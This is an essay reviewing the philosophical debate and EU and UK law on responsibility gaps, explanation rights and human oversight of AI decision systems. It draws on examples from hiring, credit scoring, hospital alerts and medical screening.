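Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are usually held responsible for what a machine does because they can control it or at least predict its behavior. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that nobody wrote or could foresee, so Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. Society would have to give up such machines or accept harm for which no one is responsible.

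Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. As Veluwenkamp summarises it, a just war requires that people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow rejects much the same candidates for responsibility that Human Rights Watch later considered, from the programmer to the robot itself, and concludes that armies should not send such machines into war.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) look for a way to close the responsibility gap in decisions such as hiring. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, too low because of her race and gender. If the company lets the system decide alone, April may have nobody to blame. The developers, the accreditation agency and the company may all have been careful, because bias against a small group can go unnoticed when the overall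 statistics are good. The system may even be the least biased that anyone could build. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human in the loop, a manager called Herbert, who makes each decision and can be directly responsible for it.

Herbert's presence isn't enough, because people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If Herbert has good reason to trust the system and follows its advice, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

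Baum and colleagues also consider a case in which Herbert disagrees with the system. He puts April among the three best applicants, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when the reviewer agrees with it or already has conclusive reasons, and that otherwise it undermines the knowledge the reviewer needs in order to be responsible.

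### Explanations that give reasons

The proposed remedy is a reason explanation, which presents the most important pieces of information the system treated as reasons for or against its recommendation. It also shows how much weight each had and whether anything cancelled it. The reviewer can then find out whether the disagreement is about the facts or about how the facts bear on the recommendation.

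The ward's alert could produce both kinds of disagreement. If the explanation showed that a very low oxygen reading had raised the score, and the nurse could see that the sensor clip had slipped, the disagreement would be about a fact. If it showed that a normal pulse had lowered the score, and she knew that the patient took beta blockers, the disagreement would be about the pulse's significance rather than its value, because a normal pulse is not reassuring in a patient taking that medication. In either case she would know what to do with the score, which she could not have known from the number 31 alone.

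This argument has limits, some of which Baum and colleagues concede. A reviewer can sometimes settle a disagreement by comparing the system's track record with their own. Some decisions leave no time for explanations or matter too little to need them. And a choice made without knowing the system's reasons is arbitrary only if the reviewer has no other way to check. The nurse can examine the patient, but Herbert can't observe how April would have done the job, so the argument is stronger for hiring than for the ward.

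The explanation must also be accurate. Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may contain nothing that resembles a chain of reasoning. They suggest taking the reasons from a simpler model fitted to the network, the kind of approximation that Babic and colleagues warn against. If the stated reason is wrong, Herbert may still not know that he is discriminating, and he will be more confident that he isn't.

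### Doubts about the gap

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap to close. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, counts a lack of responsibility as a gap only if the system's autonomy causes it. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is obviously to blame for not taking care. Anyone who uses such a machine recklessly or to cause harm is also to blame. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone has been careful, and Königs challenges those who believe in them to describe such cases. He adds that even if gaps exist, they are not much of a problem.

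In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies that nobody can coherently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them, because the words already imply that something that ought to be there is missing. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Königs had already noted that if a gap is by definition a problem, his claim becomes that there are no gaps.

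Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think people should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

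Veluwenkamp's 2022 article shows why it may help to separate the question of whether anyone is responsible from the question of whether others can find out who is. If the hospital kept no record of the summary's contents, someone may be to blame for the missed collapse, but the family may never learn who.

Baum and colleagues describe the kind of case Königs wants, in which careful people build a good system and it still treats someone badly. Whether this leaves a troubling responsibility gap depends on what the system did. If the alert missed a patient because of a rare combination of readings that no reasonable test would have found, the patient's family is in much the same position as the family of someone who dies from a rare drug reaction. They deserve the truth and perhaps compensation, but it isn't clear that they are entitled to blame anyone. April, however, has suffered discrimination,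 and Baum and colleagues argue that she can reasonably want somebody to admit the wrong and apologise, which the victim of a natural disaster cannot. Even in her case, an explanation helps only if the reviewer gets it before deciding.

### The person who takes the blame

People may also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of an operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

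Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, illustrates the idea with a 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly, while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people predictably lose attention when they have to watch a machine that rarely fails. The company had created a job that few people could do well for long, though this doesn't entirely excuse the driver, who chose to stream a show at work. Htin describes a different problem for social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

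Baum and colleagues cite the same crash to show how a human on the loop provides an obvious candidate for responsibility. That person is also convenient to blame. Baum and colleagues would hold the operator responsible only if she could have known what she was doing, but an employer or a court may not be so careful. On the ward, the nurse's cancellation may be the only human action in that night's log. Explanations could make her position worse. If the screen had listed twelve reasons for the page and she had eight seconds to read them, the hospital could later argue that it had told her everything.

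### Handlers and engineers

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes. Soldiers who use it need to predict what it will do. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, have been in service for decades with little or no AI. Soldiers can use these weapons responsibly if they know when the weapons work and when they don't. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. When someone is supervising it, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat.

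Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps show the parts of a dog photograph that a classifier relied on. One heatmap shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "flute", and they look almost the same. Wood worries that armies will treat explanations as a substitute for training and assume that anyone who can read an explanation can operate any system.

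Wood would rather have soldiers work with an opaque system as a handler works with a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it will behave and when it may not. An animal psychologist who could explain the dog's motives better might still be worse than the handler at predicting what it will do. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and that a stranger with a written description of all six would struggle to tell them apart.

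This is an argument against relying on explanations of single outputs. It doesn't show that control is possible without understanding, because a good handler understands what the dog can do, as the tracing condition requires. Wood supports the comparison with reasoning and examples, not with trials of soldiers using AI, and a dog gives its handler more information than most software does. Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food nearby. The risk model produces a score, and a wrong score may look as certain as a right one. Wood also wants each system to have a dedicated handler who works with it from training through deployment. Few hospitals could provide one on a ward where the nurses change every shift.

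## What people affected by a decision are owed, and what the law asks of the reviewer

An overseer can control an AI system well without being able to explain each of its decisions. But someone refused a loan or turned down for a job usually wants a reason, and several philosophers argue that people are entitled to one however accurate the system is. European and British law now grants part of what these philosophers ask for, and also places some demands on the reviewer.

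### Why a correct decision may still need a reason

Catherine Taylor, an American, was turned down for a job with the Red Cross because a data broker had confused her with a woman of the same name and birthday who had faced drug charges. Kate Vredenburgh discusses the case in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Taylor could show that the background check was wrong because she found out what was in it. If the Red Cross had told her only that an accurate screening system had rejected her, she would have had nothing to dispute.

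Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning the ability to represent their own interests and values to those who make decisions about them. Before a decision, people need to know the rules to plan. Afterwards, they need to know how the decision-maker applied them to point out a mistake or an injustice. She thinks this interest is strong enough to support a right because people can't easily walk away from employers, courts and welfare offices, and because all real institutions get things wrong.

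Part of her argument holds even if the system makes no mistakes. Suppose a bank's system never refuses anyone who would have repaid the loan. A rejected applicant would have no error to correct, but she would still want to know whether to pay off a credit card, wait until she has been in her job longer or give up on the house. The case for explaining past decisions is weaker here, although the applicant would need some way of knowing that the system never errs.

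*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) centres on this interest in planning. People need to know what causes a result before they can work towards it. When an opaque system makes life-changing decisions, people can't tell which changes would affect the outcome, so they can't shape their lives according to their own goals. An explanation helps an applicant less if the deciding factor is something she can't change, such as her age, but it could still save her years of effort on things that make no difference.

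A ruler might make excellent decisions without having any right to make them. Likewise, an algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle whether a company or government may use it to make decisions about people's lives. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who hold power over it are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. They can't do so if the powerful are unable to explain how they reach decisions, including the part that computers play. On this view the explanation is owed to the whole community, so a private letter to each rejected applicant would not be enough, but a public account that journalists and inspectors could check might be.

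Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors who can't explain their decisions give patients less effective and less respectful care. He would allow opaque systems only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose output the doctor can confirm independently. He rejects London's comparison of these systems to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. The two cases do seem different, because a doctor who prescribes lithium can usually tell the patient what the diagnosis is and why it calls for lithium, even if nobody knows how lithium acts on the brain. A doctor who relies on an unexplained diagnosis can't give the patient even that explanation.

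The ward's alert only partly fits Chan's exception for co-pilots. A nurse can confirm that a grey, breathless patient is in trouble, but the alert is most useful when it predicts trouble in a patient who still looks well, and she then has little evidence to check it against.

### Would openness about goals and error rates be enough?

In *Transparency as design publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose instead that organisations publish what an algorithm is for, how they measure its success, how well it does by that measure and what evidence they have. Like Babic and colleagues, they distrust simplified explanations, which they think can mislead the public about whether a model is fair. They rely on Rawls's idea of procedural justice, as do the reliabilists whom Buijsman criticises. On their view, if an organisation consistently uses a model that pursues a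 justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on wrong predictions.

Buijsman proposed something similar for the general public in *Transparency for AI systems* (2024). Organisations would disclose which values a system is meant to respect, how the designers turned those values into requirements and how well the system meets them. This is more useful than a description of the neural network to a voter or journalist who wants to know whether a city should be using the system at all. It would also largely satisfy Lazar.

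A published error rate doesn't help someone contest a single decision. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would have repaid. If the bank publishes this error rate, each applicant learns that there is a 5% chance the bank was wrong about her. All 1,000 learn the same thing, so none has a ground for appeal that the others lack. The employee who hears the appeals could reject them all or reassess every application from the beginning, but the error rate would not help identify the 50 who would have repaid.

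Criminal trials, the usual example of procedural justice, also count against the proposal. They are fair partly because the defendant hears the charge, sees the evidence and can appeal. A court that kept the evidence secret would not have a fair procedure, even if it published its rate of wrongful convictions. Loi and his colleagues say that their kind of openness meets a demand for impersonal justification, which differs from what an explanation of one decision provides. So a city might owe the public an account of the system and also owe the rejected applicant an account of her case.

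### Who has to know what

The law divides this knowledge among several people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data an organisation uses. The AI Act regulates AI systems and places most duties on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. On the ward, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since changed it.

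| Rule | Who has to know | What they have to know | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a solely automated decision | That the decision was automated, the logic involved and the likely consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The employee who intervenes when that person objects | Not stated | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its outputs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
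| AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer | What the system can and can't do, how to notice faults, and how to override or stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The overseer whom the deployer appoints | Enough to be competent for the job | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
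| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | 5 February 2026 |

None of these rules expressly requires the overseer to know which component produced an output.

### The GDPR and the credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

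Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement in those decisions was little more than a symbolic act.

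A harder case arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a customer, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the details and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the customer would have had no way to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

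Under the SCHUFA ruling, a person's rights depend on which step in the decision process determined the outcome. Somebody therefore has to find out how much the bank relied on the score, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the bank's records show that its staff refused nearly everyone with a score below a certain level, the score was probably decisive, even if staff signed the refusal letters.

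In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what the customer must receive. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

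A statement such as "you would have passed with two more years at your address" is a counterfactual explanation. Loi and his colleagues think such explanations can mislead people about the model as a whole, and this one may, but it gives the applicant something to check. Engineers can produce it by changing an input and running the model again, without understanding the network. Meeting the court's standard therefore takes less technical insight than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. But an employee who hears the objection should know at least as much about the case as the applicant does, or the two can't have a useful argument about it.

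### The AI Act and its delays

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. If the ward's vendor knows that the alert works poorly for patients on beta blockers, the warning belongs in these instructions. They must also describe any technical means of explaining the system's outputs, but only "where applicable".

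Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so a hospital and a border post may need different arrangements. The list covers much of the knowledge and power included in Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help the hospital find out why no doctor came.

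These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The ward's alert would probably fall under the later date.

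Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys the alert in 2027 and never changes it might never have to meet Article 14. The amendments also let the Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits.

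The same amendments weakened the original Act's general requirement that providers and deployers ensure their staff are sufficiently literate in AI. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms.

The Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on an Annex III system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, it applies even if a person made the final choice. April, the applicant whom a biased hiring system ranked too low, could use it if the company's manager had followed the ranking. The family of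 the patient on the ward probably couldn't, because the article excludes medical devices that count as high-risk only under product safety law.

April would be entitled to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the manager simply accepted the ranking, the ranking was the main element. The article doesn't make clear whether the company must also explain how the system arrived at it, which is what she would most want to know.

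The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but they did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a company could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, so Article 86 applies to none. After that, it could base another argument on the exemption for older systems.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards in Article 22C include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely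 automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influenced the outcome. Adding a reviewer whose involvement is just enough to count as meaningful can therefore take away the affected person's rights under that article, and may leave them with less protection than if a machine had decided alone.

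In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee also objected that technology companies can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make the involvement meaningful. The reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

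This standard is demanding. If the nurse reads the alert's summary before she looks at the patient, the summary may influence what she sees, so she might have to form her own opinion first to meet the standard in full. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time available. The committee's report is not law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

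### What an official must find out

Huq argues that British public law already requires officials to know something about the systems they rely on. He starts from a 1970s dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the previous council's plan to replace them. The minister doubted the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He concluded that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

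Huq would apply the same test to an official who acts on an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. Suppose a benefits officer stops someone's payments because a model has flagged the claim as likely fraud. Under Huq's approach, besides reading the file, the authority should have found out whether the model was designed for this kind of claim and how often its flags are wrong. How much it has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the model.

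Huq explains that courts mostly leave it to the authority to decide what inquiries to make, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests stricter review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more central the recommendation's reliability becomes.

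If courts accept the argument, the official will need roughly the evidence that reliabilists ask for, but she won't need to trace the flag to a component. The argument concerns public authorities, so a bank's customers would get no similar protection from it.

### The risk of disagreeing with the machine

A reviewer may have the information and authority the law requires and still be afraid to use them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, on how juries might treat a radiologist who overrules an AI system. The researchers asked 1,334 adults to imagine themselves as jurors and read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether it had flagged the abnormality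 and whether the jurors learned its error rate. The table shows how many jurors sided with the patient.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned how often its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

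The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. Information about false alarms removed all of this disadvantage in the brain-bleed case but only about two-fifths of it in the cancer case. Participants read short accounts, without witnesses, lawyers or jury deliberation, so the percentages don't predict verdicts in real trials. The experiment also covered only cases in which the radiologist was wrong.

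Real lawsuits have a similar bias. A radiologist who ignores a false alarm will seldom be sued, because the patient comes to no harm. If the radiologist ignores a correct alarm, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the machine had found the problem. Ordering another scan is therefore safer for the doctor either way. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors protect themselves by ordering unnecessary tests that cost money and make patients anxious.

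So Article 14 may guarantee the nurse a button for cancelling pages without making it safe for her to press it. A hospital could make it safer by recording her reasons and keeping figures on false alarms. If only two in ten pages are for patients who are getting worse, cancelling one looks less careless than it would if people assumed the alerts were always right. Error rates gave the rejected loan applicant no ground for appeal, but they can help a reviewer defend a reasonable decision. Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they have time.

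According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants rules requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

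## The case for changing the human's role instead

Some researchers argue that people are bad at checking a machine that is usually right, however much they know about it. They conclude that institutions should change the human reviewer's job before deciding what the reviewer has to know. Current laws on human review are based on the assumption that a competent person with the right information can catch an AI system's mistakes.

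The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. The operator gets out of practice and is left with the rare emergencies that require the most skill. The ward has this problem too. If the alert detects trouble earlier than nurses can, a nurse who finds nothing wrong with a patient can't tell whether the alert is mistaken or early.

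### Forty-one policies and a missing test

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise the official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

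Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't do what the policies expect, since they often follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Second, a human reviewer makes a poor algorithm seem safe to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias remain.

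The reviewer also draws blame away from more powerful people. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the technology companies blamed the operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they put such a system into use.

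Green still wants a check on algorithms, and proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency must rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that require little discretion. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and use the algorithm only if research shows that its help improves their decisions.

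An agency that relies on a human check must also show that the check works. Green suggests testing it in the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will do the job, and monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body must approve the agency's case. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

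Suppose the hospital tested the nurses' power to cancel pages. In a trial, the alert generates 1,000 pages, 200 of them for patients who are getting worse. Nurses cancel 500 pages, including 40 of those 200. The check saves doctors 460 needless visits but leaves 40 patients without a doctor they needed. The managers might or might not accept that result, but they don't know what the check does until they count the cancellations.

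Such a test can't settle every objection to a system. Green argues that using an accurate tool for unjust surveillance would be wrong even with a perfect reviewer, and that having one might make the surveillance harder to object to. He also leaves open how far better design and training could improve human review.

### Regulating the person and the machine together

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a common regulatory mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see something an algorithm does badly, add a person who ought to do it well, and expect to get the strengths of both. But a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone, so the law should regulate the whole system. Crootof and her co-authors disagree with each other about the merits of automation and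 take no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make any given decision.

They want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do, and they distinguish nine roles. The table applies these to the nurse.

| Role | Purpose | What the nurse would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual circumstances | Where the alert fails, and how the patient is doing |
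| Resilience | Stop the system or take over in an emergency | How to switch it off and monitor patients by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Why this patient did or did not need a doctor |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | What matters to the patient and the family |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | What she is answerable for, and enough to do it well |
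| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | Very little |
| Friction | Slow the process down | When a pause is worth the delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a person in a job | Nothing about the alert |
| Interface | Help people use the system | What its messages mean and how to explain them |

Only some of these roles require her to know much about the alert. The roles can also conflict. Delaying a page might prevent a needless visit but could harm a patient who is deteriorating quickly. A hospital that holds the nurse accountable without giving her what she needs to correct errors has put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

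Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation. They draw lessons about the design of the technology, the people who operate it and the organisations those people work in. For example, the symptom-based guidelines written after Three Mile Island made the operators' task easier instead of requiring them to diagnose problems better.

### Decisions that people can explain without the AI

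Buijsman offers a way to change the person's role without first making AI explainable. He would let people use an opaque system in serious decisions if they can explain the final decision without referring to the system. This rules out many arrangements in which the output is the decision, or close to it, and the person can only accept or reject it. The ward's alert is one of these, because it pages the doctor unless the nurse cancels. Buijsman gives three examples of a better division of work.

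*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians at one hospital about a widely used program that warns of sepsis. All six had come to ignore it. One said its warnings came three to four hours after staff had recognised the illness. The researchers then built SepsisLab, a prototype that suggests which laboratory tests would make its prediction less uncertain.

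For tests nobody has run, SepsisLab generates many plausible results and repeats its prediction with each. The spread of those predictions, U, measures its uncertainty. It then estimates the average spread that would remain if staff knew the result of test i, called Uᵢ, and puts first the test with the largest value of:

U − Uᵢ

On past patients' records, the model scored 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program chose. These scores measure how well a classifier separates two groups, the same measure Wu and Zhang used for faces.

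The clinicians have to know what the tests mean and when to order one the program hasn't suggested. They don't need to know why it suggested a test, because they can justify their diagnosis by the results. But the example is less clear-cut than Buijsman suggests. The program doesn't directly recommend whether to diagnose sepsis, as he says, but the prototype also displays a sepsis risk score, which could influence a clinician's judgment as any other prediction might.

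The six clinicians liked the prototype, but they tried it for only about half an hour each, with data from ten past patients. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the prototype improved diagnoses or patients' health.

In Buijsman's account of a Swedish breast screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either flagged possible cancer, the woman went for further tests. This saved work and detected more cancers.

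The radiologist must be able to read a mammogram but doesn't need to know anything about the AI, because they don't see its opinion and so can't be influenced by it. The doctors who do the further tests must know how to interpret them, but not why the AI flagged the scan. The programme's managers need error rates for the radiologist and the AI together.

For example, suppose each reader finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 3 of 100 healthy women. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 96 cancers but wrongly flag almost 6 healthy women in 100. If they miss the same cancers, the second reader finds no additional ones. Two radiologists would get the same results under the same rule, so the AI detects more cancers only if it is more accurate than the second radiologist or misses different cancers.

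Under this design, if the AI alone flags a scan, the woman's doctor can later explain the diagnosis but may not be able to say why she was called back. Buijsman acknowledges that a false alarm can seriously harm her. The programme's justification for recalling these women is the system's reliability.

**Insurance claims.** New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public insurer for accidental injuries, uses statistical models to approve claims. According to ACC (2018), the system accepts straightforward claims without manual review, sends the others to staff and never declines a claim. ACC says it receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 97%, which leaves roughly 60,000 not accepted.

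In Buijsman's description, employees treat the claims they receive as complicated cases and assess them without help from the AI. They need to know the rules and the facts of the claim, but not the score or how the model calculated it. A claimant they turn down can ask them why. The insurer needs to check samples of the automatic approvals, because people who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain.

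This design works well because a wrong approval costs the insurer money but doesn't deny an injured person help. A wrong referral can do more harm to claimants. If the model sends one group's claims to staff more often, people in that group may wait longer and face more questions, even if the staff treat every claim fairly.

The hospital could borrow from the screening trial by removing the nurse's cancel button and letting either the nurse or the alert summon a doctor. The nurse would then need to recognise a sick patient but not judge the alert. With the figures from the imagined trial, doctors would see the 40 patients whose pages nurses had cancelled but would also make 460 more needless visits. After enough of those, they might start ignoring the pages, as the clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study ignored their sepsis warnings.

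### What separation costs and what it leaves in place

Keeping an accurate system from making final decisions can make those decisions less accurate. Suppose a model became better than ACC's staff at identifying claims that the scheme doesn't cover. If it could only approve claims, the less accurate staff would still decide which ones to refuse. Green might let such a model make refusals too, if the rules left little to discretion and the public approved. Buijsman would still want someone who could explain each refusal.

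He concedes that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better results even after allowing for misuse by staff and mistakes that are hard to correct. The case for separation would then rest on what people are owed, including an explanation they can contest. But he doubts that hospitals and companies will often get such results when they ask staff only to accept or reject an output.

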